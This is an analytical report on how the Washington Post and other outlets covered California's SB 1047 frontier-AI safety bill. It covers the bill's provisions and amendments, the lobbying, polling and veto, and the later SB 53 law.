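# The Washington Post's coverage of state AI legislation, including California's SB 1047

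## The California bill and the newspaper that covered it

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest artificial intelligence models test them for catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Washington Post, a daily newspaper in the US capital, reported on the bill from its introduction to the veto. The newspaper has since covered later AI laws in California and New York, and federal attempts to override such laws.

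SB 1047's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and usually one of the most expensive to train. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21. After amendments in August, the Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28 and the Senate accepted the new text 30–9 the next day, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill sorted models by size and not by the risk of their use.

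### Which models the bill covered

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operations threshold every year, while the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation.

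Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, would have easily met both of the bill's thresholds. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5×10^26 operations, five times the computing threshold. Epoch AI also estimates that the training cost $490 million, based on 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about two dollars per chip-hour, and even at a quarter of that price, the training would have cost more than the $100 million threshold.

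Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, would have fallen outside SB 1047 because the bill excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train, however much computing they used. Comments by Anthropic suggest that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Working from those comments, Epoch AI estimates that training took about 3.4×10^25 operations, a third of the bill's threshold, though the estimate is uncertain and its range reaches 10^26.

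Both of these models came out after the veto, as did every model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 operations. The first was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch's data cover only publicly announced models, but by its estimates, the legislature was voting on rules for models that no company had yet released.

The bill also covered some fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on developer duties of their own only if the work used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting Grok 4 to legal work would have had no duties under the bill.

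### What developers would have had to do

The duties all referred to "critical harm", a term with four branches in the bill:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, where a model carries them out or gives precise instructions;
- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
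- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the result.

Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether staff had followed it. The company would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state attorney general on request. A "full shutdown" meant halting training and every copy the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran on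 their own machines, which mattered a good deal to makers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. From January 1, 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, to the attorney general within 72 hours.

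The bill also protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, or punish them for doing so. It also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection applied to warnings of critical harm from any of the company's models, including those too small to be covered by the bill's other rules.

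The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages and court orders. A developer that broke the safety duties could be fined only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of that cost for Grok 4, the maximum fines would have been about $49 million and $147 million. Separate penalties, which did not depend on any harm or threat, applied to certain breaches of the whistleblower rules and to violations by outside auditors and operators of large computing clusters.

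### The August 2024 amendments

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times, and the changes that mattered most to the public argument came in August. On August 15 the Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill 11–3 on condition of amendments, which entered the text four days later. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the amendments point by point in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote as an advocate, but the bill's final text confirms his main points.

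Earlier drafts would have set up a Frontier Model Division, a state office to issue guidance and receive developers' safety certifications. The amendments removed the division and gave its main remaining tasks, such as updating the computing thresholds and writing rules for auditors, to the Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine.

The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. The bill would have required developers to certify their compliance under oath, and some critics said an engineer could go to jail for a mistake about a model's safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* treats that fear as overblown, and perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. The final text replaced the certification with an ordinary "statement of compliance", though lying in one could still break existing law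 on false documents.

The third change required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risk, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that they posed none. Reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law, means doing what a sensible person would have done in the same position. Brookings judged that the old wording probably demanded more of developers but had far less precedent behind it, so the change would likely make safety less rigorous and the law more certain. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Scott Kohler (2024), a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, noted that some advocates considered the amended bill a watered-down compromise. They also objected to the narrower power to act before any harm had occurred.

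The same amendments added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Calvin said the floor was permanent and that no agency could change it. That is true of the dollar amount, apart from inflation adjustments, but the final text let the Government Operations Agency change the accompanying threshold for computing operations.

A news story about the bill needs to be compared with the version that was current when the story was published. A June 2024 article that mentions perjury was correct when it appeared, but the same statement would have been wrong in September.

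### Federal preemption

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject within its powers. If Congress wrote its own testing rules for frontier models and forbade states to add to them, California could no longer enforce tests like those in SB 1047, though it could keep any provisions that Congress had left alone. Under section 22609 of the bill, the act would not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law".

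Companies have a practical reason to want preemption, since one national law may be easier to obey than dozens of different state laws. The Post explained this in its first story on the bill, *California Lawmaker Unveils Landmark AI Bill* (2024), which the trade site Data Center Knowledge republished under licence. The story cites a count by BSA, a software industry group, of 407 AI-related bills active in 44 states, up from 191 bills five months earlier. A BSA executive told the paper that a strong national law would give everybody clarity.

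State Senator Wiener told The Washington Post that he would welcome a strong federal law, adding "but I'm not holding my breath", and Kohler reported the same position in September. The harder case is preemption without a federal standard to replace the state rules. This can happen under a moratorium, which is a federal ban on state AI rules for a set number of years.

### The Washington Post

Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the technology industry, and Cat Zakrzewski, who covered technology policy, wrote the Post's story about the Assembly vote, *California AI bill passes State Assembly, pushing AI fight to Newsom* (2024). The Benton Institute, a nonprofit that follows communications policy, published a summary under the same title. The syndicated copy of the February story credits only the newspaper.

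Reporters like these work for the newsroom, which is a separate department from the opinion section. In February 2026, Matt Murray ran the newsroom as executive editor and Adam O'Neal was the opinion editor. An editorial gives the position of the paper's editorial board, while a signed opinion piece gives its writer's view. A Post editorial against state AI laws is therefore not evidence of how De Vynck or Zakrzewski saw them, and an error in a news story does not count against the editorial board's argument.

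Both departments are under the paper's owner, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who bought it in 2013 (CJR, *What the Post Cuts Will Do*, 2026). Bezos holds it privately, and according to Michigan Public (2026) the company would not confirm even basic figures about its newsroom and subscriptions.

Amazon sells AI services and rents out computing power, and SB 1047 would have required operators of very large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic. A report carried by TribLive in August 2024 described Anthropic as "backed by Amazon and Google" and as a supporter of the bill, after Wiener had adopted some of the company's suggestions. It is therefore hard to say whether a newspaper trying to serve Amazon would have favored or opposed the bill. Amazon's stake in the bill is a good reason to check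 the Post's articles against other records, but it does not show that Bezos or Amazon influenced any of those articles.

The best-known complaints about interference by the Post's leadership concern the opinion pages, which Bezos redirected in 2025. Marty Baron, a former executive editor, blamed the paper's troubles partly on that change and partly on "a gutless order to kill a presidential endorsement" shortly before the 2024 election. Tobitt (2026) includes Baron's statement in *Washington Post to cut one-third of all staff*, a report on the Post's 2026 layoffs for the British trade publication Press Gazette.

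Those layoffs, on February 4, 2026, hit the technology desk hard. The Post first said it was cutting a third of its staff, but CJR's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026) later put the loss at nearly half the newsroom. Tobitt cites the media newsletter Status as reporting that about three-quarters of the 20 people covering the technology industry lost their jobs, including most of the San Francisco bureau. *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs* (Roush, 2026) reported that the paper laid off Nitasha Tiku, who wrote about Silicon Valley culture. The paper also laid off Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon. Neither Tobitt nor CJR lists De Vynck or Zakrzewski among the departures.

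Murray's memo to staff that day named technology as one of the subjects the Post would now focus on. Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Laid Off One Third of Its Staff* (2026) noted that this focus apparently did not spare the reporter who covered the owner's company from the layoffs. If the Post has published less about state AI laws since February 2026, the loss of so many technology reporters may explain the drop as well as a change in editorial interest would.

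## News reports on the bill, from introduction to veto

The Post's news stories on SB 1047 mostly covered the bill's introduction, a floor vote and the veto. These were public events that others also recorded, so readers can check much of what the paper printed.

### The February story

The Washington Post first covered the bill in February 2024, under the headline "In Big Tech's backyard, a California state lawmaker unveils a landmark AI bill". The syndicated copy has a shorter title. Citing a copy of the bill, the paper reported that companies would have to test new models for "unsafe" behavior, protect them from hackers and build in a way to shut them down completely. They would also have to disclose their testing protocols to the California Department of Technology. If a model caused "critical harm", the state attorney general could sue. The paper reported that the bill was introduced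 on Thursday, which was February 8, but the legislative record gives the date as February 7.

The Post's February story did not explain what critical harm meant or how large a model had to be before the rules applied. The first omission confused at least one commenter on Slashdot, a technology forum that linked to the story in *In Big Tech's Backyard*. The commenter complained that the harms were unspecified, and another replied that the bill had a whole paragraph listing them. A third posted long extracts from the bill as introduced, which show a bigger gap in the Post's account. The story described tests "before releasing" a model, but the developer's duties began before training. The developer first had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the planned model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological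 weapon. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury, a provision that the story did not mention and that the August amendments removed. If it could not, it had to write and follow a detailed safety protocol.

The Post quoted Wiener, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, Josh Albrecht of the AI start-up Imbue, Craig Albright of the software industry group BSA, and Marcus Molinaro, a Republican congressman who had spoken about Congress's slow progress at a Post event. None of the five opposed the bill in the story. The Post gave the opposing case in its own words, predicting that much of Silicon Valley would call the bill too aggressive and hard on start-ups, and noting that some start-ups and investors thought it shortsighted to single out large models. Seven months later, Newsom gave a version of the objection about large models as his reason for the veto.

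BSA, whose members include Microsoft and IBM, also supplied the story's main statistic, the rise from 191 to 407 state AI bills, which the Post called dramatic. But the Post described the 407 as bills active in February and the 191 as bills introduced by September, so the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing. Neither number counts laws. The Post reported separately that several states had passed laws on particular risks, such as hiring discrimination and election deepfakes, and that about a dozen had ordered studies of AI's effects. BSA had a reason to publicize a large number, since Albright was arguing in the same story for a single national law. The Post named BSA and two of its members, so readers could take that interest into account, but it gave no other count.

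Just over halfway through the story, the Post disclosed that the bill had been drafted with involvement from the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement in which AI researchers and executives compared AI's dangers to those of pandemics and nuclear weapons. Wiener told the paper that he had also consulted tech workers, chief executives and activists. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener in August, supports the disclosure. It listed the center's Action Fund as one of the bill's three sponsors, alongside Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that promotes it, and the legislator is its "author". The Post called Wiener the sponsor, which is normal usage in Washington but could hide those groups' role from a reader who looked up the bill.

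The Post wrote that the patchwork of state bills "could" push industry toward Congress, but it gave no date. It had firmer evidence that other states might copy California. After California passed a privacy law in 2018, nearly a dozen states enacted their own, according to an association of privacy professionals, while Congress passed none.

### The Assembly vote

De Vynck and Zakrzewski reported the Assembly vote on August 28, the day it took place, and correctly expected the Senate to approve the amended bill quickly. The Benton Institute summarizes the story's main claims without quotations.

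The Washington Post wrote that the bill would enact "the nation's strictest regulations" on AI companies. On the same day, Wiener's office called it a "light touch, commonsense measure" that turned the largest companies' voluntary commitments into law. Both descriptions are defensible, since a modest law can be the strictest in a country that has very few. The Post's phrase is harder to defend when the bill is compared with Colorado's AI law, which that state's governor had already signed. Legal Dive described that law as requiring developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, with civil penalties for those who did not. SB 1047 demanded more of each company it covered, including outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but it would have covered only a handful of companies, many fewer than Colorado's law. "Strictest"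 therefore describes the bill's demands on each developer better than its reach. The Associated Press report *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, carried by ABC News, made the safer claim that the rules would have been some of the first in the nation for large-scale models.

De Vynck and Zakrzewski's account of liability was too narrow. They wrote that the attorney general could sue companies that failed to conduct the tests if their technology was then used to harm people. By the Post's description, a company could run every test, learn that its model gave real help to people building biological weapons, and release it anyway without risking a lawsuit. Under the bill's final text, releasing the model would itself have broken the law.

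The Post was also too strict in reporting that someone must first come to harm. The attorney general could seek fines over an imminent threat to public safety, and the bill did not make court orders depend on harm. The public broadcaster KQED simplified the bill in a similar way in *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, reporting that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. KQED did explain that this was a change from earlier drafts, a point the Benton summary leaves out.

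The reports differ most visibly on the vote count. The Post and San Jose Inside's *CA Bill to Rein in AI Likely Headed to Newsom's Desk* gave it as 41–9. Wiener's office announced 49–15 the same day. Two weeks later, Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) reported 45–15. The final recorded vote was 48–16.

The Assembly's rules can explain most of the differences in reported vote totals. The California State Assembly's *Bill Text* for its 2023–24 rules lets members add a vote they missed or change one they cast, provided they do so before the Assembly adjourns that day, no other member objects, and the outcome stays the same. A reporter who files as soon as the presiding officer announces the result may therefore give a total that is correct at the time but out of date by that night.

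Many members could still have added their votes after the first total on August 28. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists 77 members as present at the morning roll call, and the first total of 41–9 accounts for only 50 of them. San Jose Inside placed the vote in the late afternoon. The Assembly took a break at 5:46 p.m. and met again at 7:18, so members who had missed the vote could add theirs that evening. The final total had seven more votes in favor and seven more against.

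One member switching from aye to no would have changed the count from 49–15 to 48–16. The journal records that Assembly Member Dixon made a switch of that kind the same day on a workers' compensation bill. On KQED's page, the photo caption gives 41–9, but the text, updated the next morning, gives 41–16, which appears to combine the early count of ayes with the final count of noes.

Late voting is routine in the Assembly. An older Associated Press review, which CBS News carried, found that members had used the practice more than 5,000 times in one year. On one day in May, the Assembly passed 97 bills, and at least one member revised a vote on each. The state Senate allows only its two party leaders to do this (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions About California Legislative Floor Actions*), which probably helps explain why news reports agree on the Senate's 32–1 vote in May.

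The Post's 41–9 vote count was most likely an accurate early total, but it made the bill look closer to failure than it was, because a bill needs at least 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024) repeated the outdated count a month later.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday, September 29, and the Post reported it that day. Reporters could work from his signed message to the state Senate, which the Office of the Governor of California published. In it, Newsom objected to sorting models by size and cost for two reasons. First, small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quoted that phrase at the top. Second, the bill's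 rules did not depend on whether anyone used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The bill would have applied in full to a very large model that mostly drafted emails, but not to a small one trained only to design proteins.

Newsom was open to state regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and accepted that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. He said any such law must be based on "empirical evidence and science", but did not identify any part of SB 1047 that the evidence contradicted.

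A newspaper that accurately quotes an official document can also repeat its mistakes. Newsom's veto message placed the US AI Safety Institute under the "National Institute of Science and Technology", but the agency's name is the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Newsom also wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A month earlier, *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, had given the number as 35.

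Wiener's office published his response, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He called the veto a setback for public oversight of powerful companies and said voluntary commitments are unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public". He accused Newsom of faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked a basis in evidence. He complained that the governor's office had not raised these points while the bill could still be amended.

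Newsom's two objections are compatible, which weakens the charge of inconsistency. A size threshold can miss dangerous small models and also burden harmless uses of large ones. Wiener's complaint about timing is stronger. If the bill's main fault was leaving out small models, the governor's office could have asked for a lower threshold at any point in the previous seven months.

Wiener also said the veto left developers of extremely powerful AI facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". But the Post's February story had described an executive order by President Biden that used emergency powers to require companies to run safety tests on powerful systems and share the results with the federal government. Wiener's statement is true only if "restrictions" means limits on what a company may build or release, not duties to test and report.

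The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, went through the veto message line by line and concluded that Newsom had not given his real reasons. Weeks earlier, Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect", which Mowshowitz took as concern for small developers, but in the message he objected that the bill did not cover smaller models. Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom would have signed a broader bill, and suggested that worry about the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambition were likelier motives. He found one commentator, Dean Ball, who thought at least some of Newsom's explanation was sincere.

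Mowshowitz relied on Newsom's public statements and had no letter or witness to show what changed the governor's mind. The first motive he proposed also appears partly in the veto message, where Newsom wrote that the bill might curtail innovation. An accurate news report of the veto can establish that Newsom rejected the bill and what reasons he gave. Determining whether those reasons led to the veto requires other evidence, such as records of who met with the governor's office and what they asked for.

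## Reporting on the lobbying for and against the bill

In July 2024, between the Senate and Assembly votes on SB 1047, The Washington Post's *California is a battleground for AI bills* (2024) covered the state's AI bills as a matter of national politics. The summary under the headline contrasts the activity in Sacramento with Washington, where the Republican Party was pledging "free rein" for AI and action in Congress had stalled. The Benton Institute listed the article on July 19, and ITPro Today republished it as *California Is a Battleground for AI Bills*.

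The Republican platform of that month promised something narrower than free rein. Fortune (2024) quoted its promise to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which made companies share safety test results with the government. Repeal would have left other federal laws in place, and KQED reported that Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission was keen to use existing laws against misconduct in Silicon Valley. But the order was the closest federal equivalent to SB 1047. Semafor reported that the Center for AI Safety and related groups feared Trump would undo it, which gave them a reason to want similar rules in state law. The Post was right about Congress, since the country still had no federal law on the development or use of AI, as Columbia Journalism Review noted in August.

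Pressure on a governor or legislator is hard to document because much of it happens in private, but both sides in the SB 1047 fight also put their arguments in letters.

### The case against the bill

The large companies mostly warned that the bill would hurt California's economy. Meta told lawmakers that it would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google said it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in an August letter to Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, according to MPR News (2024).

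The threat to leave California was weak because the bill applied to any developer doing business there, so a company could have escaped it only by giving up the California market. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covered the bill for The American Prospect, asked researchers at leading AI companies about a possible exodus, and one called the idea "complete nonsense". OpenAI's argument for federal rules was better, though Wiener, who also wanted a federal law, did not expect Congress to pass one.

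Start-ups and their investors complained about liability and vague wording. Local News Matters (2024) reported that Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organized a letter with more than 130 founders, who claimed that the bill's language could "kill California tech". KQED later attributed the same phrase to critics including Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. On July 1 Wiener answered Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 that his goal was laudable but the bill would hinder investment, weaken the country's lead in technology and put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry.

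Wiener's side could point out that the bill's cost thresholds excluded nearly all start-ups. That answers most of the founders' direct fears, but not the worry that start-ups would lose access to free models made by larger companies. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, explained this worry in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. He feared that a developer who properly tested and published a model would be liable if a stranger modified it and caused harm. He compared this to banning the production of raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them.

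The August amendments partly addressed this objection with the reasonable-care standard and the rule on expensive fine-tuning. But the original developer remained responsible for cheap modifications, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Companies that keep their models on their own servers do not have this problem. Mozilla opposed the bill even though it says it favors AI regulation.

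Eight California Democrats in the US House, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom on August 15 to veto the bill. They argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill focused on extreme scenarios while neglecting demonstrable harms such as disinformation and deepfakes. Its neglect of deepfakes was a poor reason to reject it, since the legislature was addressing deepfakes in other bills, and Newsom signed 17 AI bills that season.

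The point about immature methods was stronger, because a company cannot easily show that it has met a safety standard if nobody agrees on how to measure safety. Columbia Journalism Review also observed that the bill did not define "unreasonable risk". Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the sponsors, replied that the guidance the representatives said was missing did exist, and that the bill did not require developers to follow it. That reply clarifies what the bill required, but a company still would not have known how much testing a court would consider enough.

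*Lies and deception*, a commentary hostile to the bill's opponents, includes Gandhi's reply and traces how the opponents cited one another. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and cited the House letter and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. OpenAI's letter then cited Pelosi and the representatives. A reporter who counted each of these as a separate judgment would have overstated how many people had judged the bill independently.

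### The case for the bill

The sponsors pointed to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in 2023 to test their models and share information about them. If the companies meant those commitments, a legal duty to do the same should add little burden. A senior safety researcher at one of the companies told The American Prospect that voluntary rules work until AI gets close to human level, when competition takes over. The researcher was anonymous, so readers cannot judge the remark by its source, but the reasoning does not depend on the source.

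The opponents answered that a company can decide for itself what counts as keeping a promise, but under a law the attorney general and the courts would decide. Technology trade groups also disputed the danger in a letter that called catastrophic harms "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real", though neither had happened.

Prominent AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI, supported it. Li and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Newspapers could quote an eminent researcher from each side, but readers learned little from those quotes about which side was right.

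At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter on September 9 urging Newsom to sign the bill. Those still working at OpenAI, Google or Meta were publicly contradicting their employer, which people seldom do for personal gain. The signers were a small fraction of the companies' staff, so the letter is better evidence that informed people were worried than of what most AI workers thought.

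Elon Musk's endorsement of the bill on August 26 surprised many people. His company xAI was building models of the size the bill targeted, and he had called Wiener an "utter scumbag". According to The American Prospect, Musk had discussed the bill days earlier with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, helped write the bill and advises xAI. Musk had warned about AI for a decade, so the endorsement fit his stated views, though the bill would have bound his competitors too.

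Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, and Wiener adopted many of them in August. The company then told Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this and that some provisions still seemed concerning or ambiguous. The American Prospect described this as just short of an endorsement. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters, which leaves out the company's doubts.

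### Money and access

The American Prospect also examined campaign contributions to the bill's opponents. It calculated that Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, the first three signers of the House letter, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill. That was nearly half of what their top 20 contributors had given them. Google was the largest source, at almost $1 million.

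These sums are weaker evidence of influence than they appear. They include gifts from the companies' employees, many of whom were probably constituents, since all three members represented parts of Silicon Valley. They also cover the members' whole careers, and most of the money probably arrived before SB 1047. A representative whose district has many technology workers might oppose such a bill without any donations. Pelosi also had other possible motives. Her household held at least $16 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Wiener wanted her seat in Congress. Many people took her statement as an attempt to weaken him before a contest with her daughter.

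The evidence about access to Newsom bears more directly on his decision. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney to lobby the governor for a veto. Kinney is the friend whose birthday dinner Newsom attended in 2020 in breach of the state's pandemic rules. Y Combinator also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom, its first formal lobbying in California, and KQED reported that OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. Hiring records can show whom a company paid and on which bill, but not what the lobbyist said or whether the governor was already convinced.

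### The polls

Both sides also claimed public support. A California Chamber of Commerce poll found 28 percent of likely voters in favor of SB 1047 and 46 percent against. Later the same month, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found 70 percent in favor. The bill's sponsors paid for two more polls, including a national one by YouGov that Fortune (2024) cited in its story on the veto.

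| Who paid | When and where | What respondents heard about the bill | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12, California | A new state agency, fines on small start-ups, companies leaving | 28% |
| AI Policy Institute | Late August, California | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophes after poor precautions | 70% |
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | May, California | Safety tests before release, and safeguards against dangers such as biological weapons | 77% |
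| Economic Security Project | September, nationwide | Nearly the same as the row above | 78% |

In its poll question, the Chamber told people that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected jobs to leave California. It then asked for their opinion "given everything you just read". The question did not mention safety. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill. The amounts are defensible, since the maximum fine on a model with $100 million in computing costs would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but a company that can spend $100 million on one training run is not a small start-up. The mention of a new agency also had some basis, because the Chamber ran the poll a week before the legislature removed the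 Frontier Model Division from the bill. However, that office would not have decided how companies built their models.

The AI Policy Institute's wording was fairer, but it was also slanted, in favor of the bill. Few people would object to holding a company liable when its product causes a catastrophe and it "did not take appropriate precautions". The question did not mention audits, compliance costs or any argument against the bill. A Democratic strategist whom The American Prospect consulted thought it much fairer than the Chamber's wording, though the Chamber's was far from neutral.

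The two polls that the sponsors paid for used almost identical language and produced almost identical results, although one surveyed Californians in May and the other surveyed voters nationwide in September. Most respondents had probably never read about SB 1047, so they were judging the description the pollsters gave them. The polls suggest that most people like the idea of safety tests for powerful AI, and that a majority did not oppose the bill even when the description was hostile. They did not measure how many people would have accepted slower innovation or higher costs in exchange. Readers learn little from a news story that reports "70 percent support" or "46 percent oppose" without the question.

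### Whether the veto was a win for the industry

The Post's report described the veto as "a major win for tech companies and venture capitalists" that "had lobbied fiercely" against the bill. Greenhut objected to this description in *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, published in The American Spectator, a conservative magazine. Greenhut works for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, and welcomed the veto. He did not dispute the Post's facts, and conceded that "it was a win for them". He complained that the Post had told a story about lobbying and special interests when the real subject was how a free society should treat a promising technology.

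The industry gained because its largest companies avoided the bill's duties and fines. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, publicly thanked Newsom for siding with "economic growth", and the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan also praised him. The phrase "tech companies" was a little broad, since Musk had backed the bill and Anthropic had leaned toward it. The win was also partly temporary, as Newsom promised to work on new rules and a year later signed SB 53, a more limited law by the same author.

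To establish that lobbying changed Newsom's mind, someone would have to show that he might otherwise have signed the bill, and he may already have been inclined to veto it. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* noted in August, before the bill reached him, that he had expressed concern about overregulating AI. He had also rejected earlier limits on technology, including a clampdown on self-driving trucks. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a news article published just after the veto, called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year.

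Supporters of the bill also lobbied, with more than 120 Hollywood figures on their side, and lost. The industry had influence even without lobbyists. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, pointed out in the same article that technology drives the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue. Concern about the budget could therefore have led the governor to veto the bill even if Andreessen Horowitz had never contacted him.

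Anthropic's influence on the bill is much easier to trace than any lobbyist's influence on Newsom's decision, because anyone can compare the drafts from before and after Anthropic's requests. No comparable record connects a lobbyist's request to the decision. The people who told reporters that donors or a future presidential campaign had swayed Newsom were mostly observers or disappointed supporters of the bill. They may well be right, but they inferred his motives from his circumstances.

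KQED handled the point much as the Post did, calling the veto "another win" for big technology companies, many of which had spent the year lobbying. In these sentences, neither outlet claimed that the lobbying worked, though a reader could easily infer it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, a trade report from February 2026, went further, stating as fact that Newsom vetoed the bill "because of objections from the tech industry". *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* made a strong claim in its title but gave readers more to judge it by, including named sources and a reply from the governor's spokesperson, who rejected the "friend-or-enemy framing" of Newsom's relations with the industry.

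Greenhut's later explanations were closer to the kind he had criticized. After Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots in 2025, Greenhut wrote in The American Spectator's *Newsom Goes Easy on AI* that the governor was not about to crush the technology industry "as he eyes a presidential bid".

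## Reporting and editorials on later state laws and federal preemption

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Arroyo's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025) counted SB 53 among the significant AI rules that California enacted that fall. Like SB 1047, it addresses catastrophic risk, but it relies on disclosure rather than liability. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing such risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The developer does not have to hire an outside auditor, build in a way to shut its models down, or hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general go to court over the release of a dangerous model, while SB 53 allows fines over a plan that is missing, misleading or ignored. A company that publishes a weak plan and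 follows it has obeyed the law, though people harmed by its model could still sue for ordinary negligence.

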